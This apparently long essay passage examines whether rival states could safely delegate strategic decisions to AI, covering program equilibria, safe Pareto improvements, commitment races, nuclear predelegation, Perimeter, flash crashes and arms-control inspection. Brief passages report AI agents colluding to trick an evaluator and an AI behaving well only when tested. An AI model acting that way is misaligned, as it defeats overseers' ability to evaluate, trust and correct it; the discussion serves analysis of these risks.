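Mutual waiting is therefore an equilibrium even if the states play only once. It works because a state that changes its own program also changes what its rival's program does. Open code makes this better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual delegation is still an equilibrium too. No program earns more than 32 against one that always delegates.

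This program, known as CliqueBot, is fragile because a single extra comma would break the match. Two states that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce the same text, so they would have to agree on the wording beforehand, which this route was supposed to avoid.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour. One of them, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to a maximum length k, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. No other program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

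Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to create an endless regress that should end in mutual defection. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both copies cooperate. If it is provable, both copies find a proof and cooperate, so the statement is true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by the theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and both searches succeed. Because the copies search only for proofs of limited length, the full argument uses a version of the theorem for such proofs.

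Critch, Dennis and Russell also found that designs that seem reasonable can behave unexpectedly even when each side sees the other's true procedures in full. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled a case they had left open, involving CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. CupodBot's rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's, but when the two meet, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. A state that chose the rule that sounds friendlier could therefore get 8 while its rival got 72. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other if k is large enough.

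Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses a program that usually simulates the other program and responds to what it does. With a small probability ε, it acts without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. This method works even if the other program is hard to interpret, so it might suit language models. With three players, however, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow without limit when ε is small. A state would also need a copy of its rival's AI to simulate it, and few governments would share the system that plans their defence.

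### Bargains when nobody agrees on the alternative

Readable programs can support many different agreements, including lopsided ones, and the players still have to choose among them. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with Chicken, a game in which each of two drivers wants the other to swerve. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who does, because each expects to do better without a deal.

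Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this called a safe Pareto improvement. The players replace their game with one that has the same strategic structure, but where no outcome is worse for anyone and at least one is better. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they ask whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The answer depends on how Alice and Bob would play Chicken, but nobody needs to predict that to prefer a version in which every outcome pays both of them more.

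Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which the second player can also make a large concession, worth 8 to the first player and nothing to the second. The second player would never make this concession on its own, but it gives them something to trade. The table lists the first player's payoff first.

| Choices | Original game | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
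| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players first commit to act on the result, then each writes down "dare" or "swerve", only as a label. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second makes the concession and the first gives 3 back. If both write "dare", they randomise between crashing and swerving instead of always crashing. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Two AI systems making threats might similarly be able to settle a clash in a way that is less harmful than a war.

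To find out how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. When players could pay each other or commit to destroying some of their own gains, improvements existed substantially more often than under earlier methods. But many games have several improvements, so players have to bargain over which to use, and payments made that harder. The method also assumes that players can transfer value without losses or limits, which states can't do with military security. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), a related paper, relies on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which may be too late if a state breaks a promise not to launch a strike.

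In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe programs that choose on behalf of players. If the programs' default choices would clash, they renegotiate and move to an outcome that is better for both players. Under the paper's assumptions, no player ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. However, both programs need to include the renegotiation step, so somebody has to add it before the programs interact.

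The difficulty that these methods address doesn't arise in the worked example. If p is 0.2, everyone can see that without a deal both states would delegate, which is worse for both. The methods would help more with the terms of a deal, such as which state gives up which systems.

### Treaties that AI systems enforce

AI systems might also enforce an agreement after making it. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, considers institutions run by AIs that match human abilities. Digital systems can preserve their goals exactly by keeping copies and correcting errors, so such an institution need not drift from its founding terms. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set one up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry out those terms for millions of years. But the powers would have to agree first, and a mistake in the terms could last as long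 as the institution.

*Treaty-Following AI* makes a more modest proposal, in which each state keeps its own AI agents but builds them to carry out orders except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. If the treaty reserved the use of nuclear weapons for humans, an agent would refuse to make that decision even if a general told it to. The article presents this as a self-executing commitment that other states can verify, if it proves technically and legally feasible. A state could still keep a second set of agents without the restriction, so its rival would need to check which ones were running. Some proposals would also have AI systems carry out mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), in which each side can destroy or switch off the other's AI data centres if the other side breaks the deal.

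### What a state can see of a rival's AI

CliqueBot and DupocBot are short programs whose behaviour follows from their code. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and neither people nor the model itself can currently read its intentions from them. Two states could exchange complete models and still not know what either model would do in a crisis. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their toy programs and language models, and expect research into models' internal computation to help close it.

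They also studied the case where each program sees only part of the other. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the rival observes, open code no longer helps and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma returns. Testing a rival's AI doesn't solve this if the AI can tell a test from real use, since it could then behave well only in tests.

In a computer experiment with eight programs, including DupocBot, Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency and caution. Transparency, from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the other program that the available information removes. Caution is the minimum probability that the other program deserves cooperation at which a program will cooperate. With caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. Raising transparency to 0.48 made full cooperation an equilibrium, and every simulated population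 reached it. With caution at 0.5, the transparency needed was no more than 0.14, while programs that demanded certainty needed complete transparency. Governments staking their survival on a rival's AI would presumably be very cautious, but the exact thresholds for eight toy programs are a poor guide to real systems.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could understand such code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. Newer models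 would probably do better.

In the main experiment, pairs of copies of the language model Kimi K2 played against each other over ten stages, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times. At every stage, each model wrote a program that could read the other program's code, and the two programs then played a ten-round game. Each model saw its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

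The deceptive models did not do substantially better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately to the other types. The programs read each other's code most in the first stage and later relied more on earlier play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. An earlier study they cite found that transparent agents trained by trial and error did not settle into cooperation.

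Repetition alone can support cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation in the experiment came from reading code. The experiment also made only the short programs transparent, not the models that wrote them. Two states' AIs could perhaps similarly bind themselves with a simple program that both governments can read, but the governments would have to make sure the AIs could not act outside it.

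### Whether the negotiators are trustworthy

A government that relies on its own AI to inspect a rival's AI has to trust its own first. If both systems are misaligned, they may have more in common with each other than with the people they represent. Duclaux and colleagues model AIs colluding against their overseers as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and suggest controlling how much AIs can learn about each other. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The openness that would help two states' AIs keep a treaty could also help them conspire against both states.

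Honesty isn't enough either. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* argued that full decision handoff will go well only if AIs are wise and competent at tasks that are extremely hard to check, really try to do what people want on those tasks, and don't seek power for themselves. The commenter thought the first two conditions might be harder to meet than the third. Negotiating a treaty between great powers is extremely hard to check, since a bad clause could take decades to show its effects. Each state would need good evidence about both its own system and its rival's, but the rival has strong reasons to keep the evidence about its system secret.

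### Racing to commit first

An AI negotiator's ability to bind itself, one of its supposed advantages, could also cause disaster. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse for it, and makes threats when it expects the other side to give in. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it has thought much or learned much about the other. Both may then commit to not giving in, like two drivers who both throw out their steering wheels and crash.

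Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each modify themselves to punish bullying but define it differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. To take made-up numbers, suppose two states are dividing gains worth 100, of which the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each state 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If each state's AI follows the rule that favours its own side, the demands add up to about 117 and each AI sees the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's example, the AIs end up in all-out war.

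Kokotajlo argues that even AIs clever enough to run a country might not foresee this problem in time, because the pressure to commit early may lead them to do so before they are wise enough. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but he doesn't find this reassuring, because people, unlike AIs, can't adopt a lifelong commitment by editing some code. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could deal with it, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop small overlaps between the two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster.

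Another proposed remedy is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see what the other has chosen and withdraw. This could prevent some crashes, but both sides would have to adopt the rule before their AIs started to commit.

### What humans would still have to agree

If states leave the agreement until after the handoff, they must first take the risk of the handoff itself. In the worked example, mutual delegation is worth 32 because there is only a 64% chance that both systems avoid disaster. Even a perfect agreement between the surviving systems can't undo that risk. To match the 50 that each state gets if both wait, the agreement would have to raise the value of parity from 50 to about 78. That is possible if the AIs' deal brings large benefits that humans could not have negotiated, but nobody knows whether it would.

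The states would also need to agree on some things before the handoff, though not on a full treaty. They would have to allow enough inspection for each side's AI to learn something reliable about the other's, and settle how and when the systems may make binding commitments. Each government would need to decide what its AI may promise on its behalf. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, by the research group Forethought, expects deals between major powers to need better-developed diplomatic frameworks, probably with monitoring and enforcement by AI. It also warns that such deals have to be made early or not at all, because a state that already knows it has won has little reason to share.

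AI systems could at least help governments negotiate better without a handoff. They could draft terms, look for trades and predict how a clause might fail, while humans still make the decisions. Governments could start before either side has given up control, when a mistake by the AI would produce a bad draft that they could still reject.

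## Historical cases: delegation under rivalry and negotiated restraint

Historical cases offer a rough check on the game theory claims that rivals push each other into delegating and that agreements to hold back last only if each side can see whether the other is complying. During the Cold War, governments gave up some control over nuclear weapons to commanders, duty officers and machines. Stock traders later gave up much more of their control over trading to software. Governments also negotiated limits on weapons and sometimes allowed inspectors on each other's soil. These cases differ in what the parties delegated or restrained, whether a rival could see it, who moved first and what followed.

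### Nuclear decisions passed down the chain

In the 1950s, American planners feared that a Soviet strike would kill the president or cut him off from his forces before he could order a response. Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, traces how this permission grew. It began in the mid-1950s with the air defence of American territory. Eisenhower broadened it in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959. Senior commanders, including those of the bomber force and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, could use nuclear weapons if a major attack left no time or no way to reach the president. Their authority lapsed as soon as they could reach him or his successor.

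Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the drafts so that nobody could assume the authority by accident or on bad information. The instructions described major attacks in order to rule out a nuclear reply to a skirmish, and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them. Retaliation could also be partly called off after launch, since bombers, unlike ballistic missiles, can turn back. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the commander had to warn the crews of manned retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

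Despite this care, the permission was broad. As Burr notes, the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas, so a general in Europe whose troops were losing to tanks could have started a nuclear war. In the Pacific, Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost contact with Washington, so for part of every day he held authority meant for emergencies. He passed it on, under similar conditions, to the next level of command, where ships and bases also had communication failures.

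The Soviet Union was not officially told about any of this. The arrangement first became public in the early 1980s, and the National Security Archive published the first documents on it in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). No commander ever used the authority. But Presidents Kennedy and Johnson seem to have continued the arrangement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, and unnamed sources told the newspaper in 1998 that some elements of it still existed.

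Soviet leaders had the same fear of losing their command in a first strike, and they gave part of the job to a machine. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, dates the start of the system, called Perimeter, to 1985. Combining that account with IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, it worked roughly like this:

1. Sensors looked for the light, seismic shocks and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
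2. If they found them, the system checked its communication links to the General Staff.
3. If the links worked and there were no further signs of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, because somebody was presumably alive to give orders.
4. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.
5. On that person's order, command missiles would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles.

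Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the fourth step existed. In a 1992 interview reproduced in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that nobody needed to push a button, although the system was to be switched on only in a crisis. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets explored an automatic trigger but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Soviet nuclear command, visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, and West Hawaii Today (2012) describes a handful of duty officers there who might have had to make the decision.

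Even if the officers did have the final say, it is unclear how much of a safeguard this was. The person on duty might have been a minister or a 25-year-old fresh from the academy, with no way to check the machine's report that the government was dead. That person could still have refused to act on the report, whereas a relay would have acted automatically.

Perimeter suggests that delegation does not always speed up decisions. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), found that the Soviets built it partly to deter themselves. Leaders who received an ambiguous warning could wait if retaliation was certain even after their deaths. Yarynich similarly told Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, that the system took "unique responsibility" away from politicians and the military.

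Perimeter could also have deterred the Americans, but only if they knew about it. Yarynich called the secrecy utter stupidity. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, experts have written about Perimeter since the early 1990s, and Thompson said in 2009 that it was still in place at a lower alert level.

Rivalry caused both of these delegations because each government was afraid of losing its leaders. Neither could see what the other had delegated, so this was not a spiral in which one side removes its human approvers because the other has. The closest thing to imitation involved equipment that was easier to observe. Korobushin said that the Americans had developed flying command posts able to transmit launch orders, and that the Soviets built a "similar but better" system in 1977.

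### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

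In this case, the Soviet military had delegated detection, but people still decided whether to launch. The danger was that they would base this decision on a machine's report. The mood of the time increased that danger. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the agency's main objective from 1981 was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. An organisation with that priority has a strong incentive to pass alarms upward, and by 1983 Andropov led the country.

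Korobushin's interview suggests that Petrov's decision mattered less than people often claim when they say he prevented a nuclear war. Satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. That left the leadership more than ten minutes to decide, since an order needed only 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. If Petrov had passed the warning on, the radar would have shown nothing a quarter of an hour later. But Korobushin was describing the official procedure nine years after the event, and frightened leaders might not have waited for radar confirmation.

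Petrov was useful because he had grounds for doubt that did not come from the satellites. An officer who sees only the AI's summary would have no such grounds. The case therefore supports adding a second, independent sensor at least as much as it supports keeping a human in the loop.

### Trading at machine speed

Stock trading comes closest to the spiral that theorists describe. By 2010, high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, accounted for more than half of American share trading. A firm couldn't read its rivals' programs, but it noticed at once when they were faster, because it lost trades. That year a company opened a cable between Chicago and New Jersey that cut a signal's round trip by around three thousandths of a second and reportedly cost about $300 million. The time saved was worth this much only because competitors' signals took longer.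 No single firm had started the race, but any firm that left it would have lost business.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to the American regulators' investigation, high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, but regained most of the sudden loss within half an hour. The fund's share of the blame remains in dispute. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded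 guilty to charges that included placing deceptive orders that day.

Many firms held back on their own, with software that paused or staff who switched it off when prices looked wrong. This made the crash worse because fewer buyers were left, and shares in some large companies briefly sold for a penny. The Chicago exchange's automatic safeguard seems to have stopped the fall in the futures by halting everyone's trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed.

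American markets had used circuit breakers, which stop all trading after a large fall, since the crash of 1987, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. In June 2010 regulators extended the idea to individual shares, adding five-minute pauses for those that moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced these pauses with price bands and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall. Trading halted across the market four times in March 2020. Firms continued to delegate as much as before. They could accept the interruptions because no competitor could use a pause to overtake them.

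A shared pause can also backfire. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 4 January 2016 and suspended them within the week, after investors had rushed to sell before the next trading halt. If states agreed to pause at a known date or level of capability, each might similarly be encouraged to delegate as much as possible to AI beforehand.

Circuit breakers would be hard for states to copy, mainly because they depend on a regulator that sees the trades and can punish a firm that ignores a halt. States have no such authority above them. After the crash, the exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but attacks in a war can't be undone.

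### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Without a regulator, rivals have to check on each other. They seldom agree to do so, even though both could gain by keeping the same balance of power without the expense of arming. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the obstacle is how much inspectors learn. A visit that confirms the absence of banned weapons may also show how to attack the base, or how weak the army is. Fear of cheating isn't a full explanation, since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. An inspection regime has to reveal enough to reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no regime can do both.

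In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. A secret effort costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. S is the value that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and δ is the discount factor. The watching state can make compliance worthwhile if

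δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. The left-hand side is the expected loss of the reward, which ends if the watching state detects the effort or if the effort succeeds and becomes obvious. A weapon that is quick to build (high λ) or decisive (high G) requires a higher τ, so the formula sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum level, beyond which the watching state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or arm than to keep the agreement.

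Suppose, with invented numbers, that deterring cheating takes at least a 60% chance of detection per period, but inspection thorough enough to give more than a 40% chance exposes the inspected state to attack. No agreement is then possible. If a new procedure raises the safe level to 70%, any inspection regime with a detection chance between 60% and 70% will work. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, even with imperfect inspection.

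Their historical evidence covers arms races that made up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They never agreed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks were. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces, but once they could count missile silos by satellite, they concluded a similar agreement, SALT I.

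Iraq after 1991 is the most troubling example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A state that refuses inspection of its AI systems could likewise be complying with its agreement while protecting something else.

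### Four attempts at restraint

#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the mines. The authority would have had wide rights of inspection, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Americans would give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and controls set up afterwards. A United Nations commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

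The trade-off fits part of this story. The plan would have opened the Soviet Union, a very closed country, to foreigners, and a CIA report of 1951 recognised that thorough inspection would expose American secrets too. But even if inspection had been harmless, the Soviets would still have objected to stopping before they learned to build a bomb while the Americans kept the knowledge and, for a time, the weapons. If the country ahead in AI proposed that everyone stop at the present level, it would be making a similar offer.

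#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The convention banning them opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, but it did not provide for inspectors. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets signed the convention and then greatly expanded their programme, partly using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover.

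In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Counted from 1975, the detection lag was four years if strong suspicion is enough, 14 if a witness is needed, and 17 if a confession is needed. If a period is one year, only the four-year lag is within the repeated game's limit of five periods at a δ of 0.9.

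Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why the treaty had no inspectors better than why it was signed at all. Secret weapons laboratories are small and look like civilian ones, so the theory predicts either intrusive inspection or no deal. American leaders probably accepted a promise without inspection because they thought that biological weapons added little to nuclear ones, and assumed that the Soviets agreed. The theory fits later events better. In 1991, American officials knew of the Soviet programme but still opposed stronger inspections, mainly to protect their own biodefence work. Recent declarations that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons also come without inspectors, and a government may sign one because it gives up little by doing so.

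#### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the best case for the theory. It covered land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night, so both sides needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have walked through America's most sensitive factories.

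In the second round, from 1985, the Americans proposed inspectors at only one production plant. They had also devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that these measures might miss some violations. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspecting data centres poses much the same problem of detecting violations without revealing the details of permitted work.

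The new procedure does not explain the outcome alone. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the Soviet leadership came to see the military's objections as a cover for waste and incompetence. Vaynman's 2026 book, discussed in the New Books Network interview *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible. The new leader and the new sensor arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

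#### START and New START

START, signed in 1991, and New START, which replaced it in 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons and used satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections to verify compliance. New START allowed 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, the Biden administration agreed with Russia in 2021 to extend it by five years. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine in 2022. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

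By 2023, Russia no longer accepted the inspection procedures it had agreed to in 2010. Vladimir Putin's explanation resembled Coe and Vaynman's argument. He said that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such sites. This may have been a pretext or a bid for leverage, but a government at war does have more reason to fear what inspectors learn. An inspection regime that two states can tolerate in calm years may therefore fail in a crisis, when they need it most.

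### How much the trade-off explains

The table puts the same questions to all the cases.

| Case | What the parties delegated or restrained | Could a rival see it? | Who moved first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authority | Nuclear use under attack, to commanders | No, until the early 1980s | United States | No use, but it outlasted Eisenhower |
| Perimeter | Retaliation, to sensors and perhaps duty officers | No, until about 1990 | Soviet Union | Reportedly still in place in 2009 |
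| 1983 alarm | Detection of an attack, to satellites | The satellites, but not their flaws | United States, around 1970 | An officer rejected the warning |
| Automated trading | Buying and selling, to software | Only through lost trades | No single firm | A crash, then compulsory pauses |
| Baruch Plan | All dangerous atomic work | Only with inspectors | United States proposed it | No deal, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
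| Biological weapons | Development and possession | Barely | United States, in 1969 | A Soviet breach lasting many years |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range land-based missiles | Yes, with inspectors | United States proposed it | 2,692 missiles destroyed, treaty ended in 2019 |
| START and New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | Yes, with satellites and inspectors | Joint limits | Large cuts, expiry in 2026 |

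The trade-off explains the form that agreements took quite well, but it explains less well whether states wanted one at all. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open in principle to a deal, and that discussions of arms control tend to skip this condition. The Baruch Plan and the end of New START both fit this argument. Coe and Vaynman might reply that governments would be more open to deals if inspection were safer, but their model assumes that each side will accept any deal that leaves it better off.

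Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper hostile to arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, so it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty gives this claim some support. The United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. Deterrence depends on how quickly a response follows a breach, and in this case it took at least five years.

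### Counting weapons and checking decisions

These eight famous cases are a small and skewed sample. The delegations among them became known only because somebody talked or an archive opened its files. The sample leaves out delegations that stayed secret and any false alarm that ended in nuclear war, since nobody would be around to compare cases after one. These cases therefore don't show that delegating nuclear decisions is safe.

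These cases also include no example of rivals agreeing on what each would delegate. The treaties limited weapons, and regulators and exchanges introduced the circuit breakers. The delegates differed from advanced AI, too. Eisenhower's commanders broadly shared his aims, Perimeter followed a few fixed rules, and the trading programs did one narrow job. None of the machines could plan or deceive, so they provide almost no evidence about scheming.

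Most of the negotiated cases concern objects that an inspector can find and count, although this is difficult for the biological convention. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. A chapter by the same two scholars in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, but inspectors of AI would have to examine both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for instance with distinct hardware or watermarks.

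That would help an inspector find a military AI system, but not learn who makes the decisions. Perimeter shows how hard this can be to learn, even with a simple machine. An inspector in its bunker could have counted the officers and photographed the switch. But former Soviet generals, who had no treaty to evade, still could not agree on whether the missiles would have launched without the officers' action.

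## Experiments and role-play exercises

Experimenters can give two groups the same decision and let only one group act through a machine, a comparison historians can't make for a real Cold War system such as Perimeter. Researchers have done this with members of the public. They have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries, and asked officials and AI specialists to role-play crises in tabletop exercises. The studies of the public are the best controlled, but they involve small sums of money and settings very different from a government. The role-plays are more like government, but so much varies between games that it is hard to say what caused an outcome.

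### People who act through machines

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people became less selfish when a machine represented them, although earlier work on human go-betweens had suggested the opposite. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma online in groups of four. Each had to decide whether to run the air conditioning when their car stopped. Running it was more comfortable but wasted energy. Half of the players decided at each stop, while the others programmed the car in advance. Over ten rounds without communication, those who programmed their cars were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off.

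*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) reports that the whole series involved 1,225 volunteers and that the effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game without cars. The researchers attribute the effect to short-term rewards being less noticeable to someone who is planning ahead. A hot driver wants cool air now, while a person writing a rule for ten stops is more likely to think about what the group needs. The effect persisted when participants could change their minds at any time, so it doesn't depend on the machine holding its owner to an earlier choice.

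Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game about avoiding a shared loss. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. The group succeeds if everyone gives 2 units in every round, but each player is tempted to give less and let the others make up the difference.

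When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each player picked one of five ready-made programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when players configured their own programs, 7 of 8 did. Players chose generous ready-made programs more often than the researchers' model had predicted, and less often chose the one that gave nothing. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the programs worked as commitment devices. People often begin by giving their fair share and then hold back because they fear betrayal, but a program keeps following the plan it was given.

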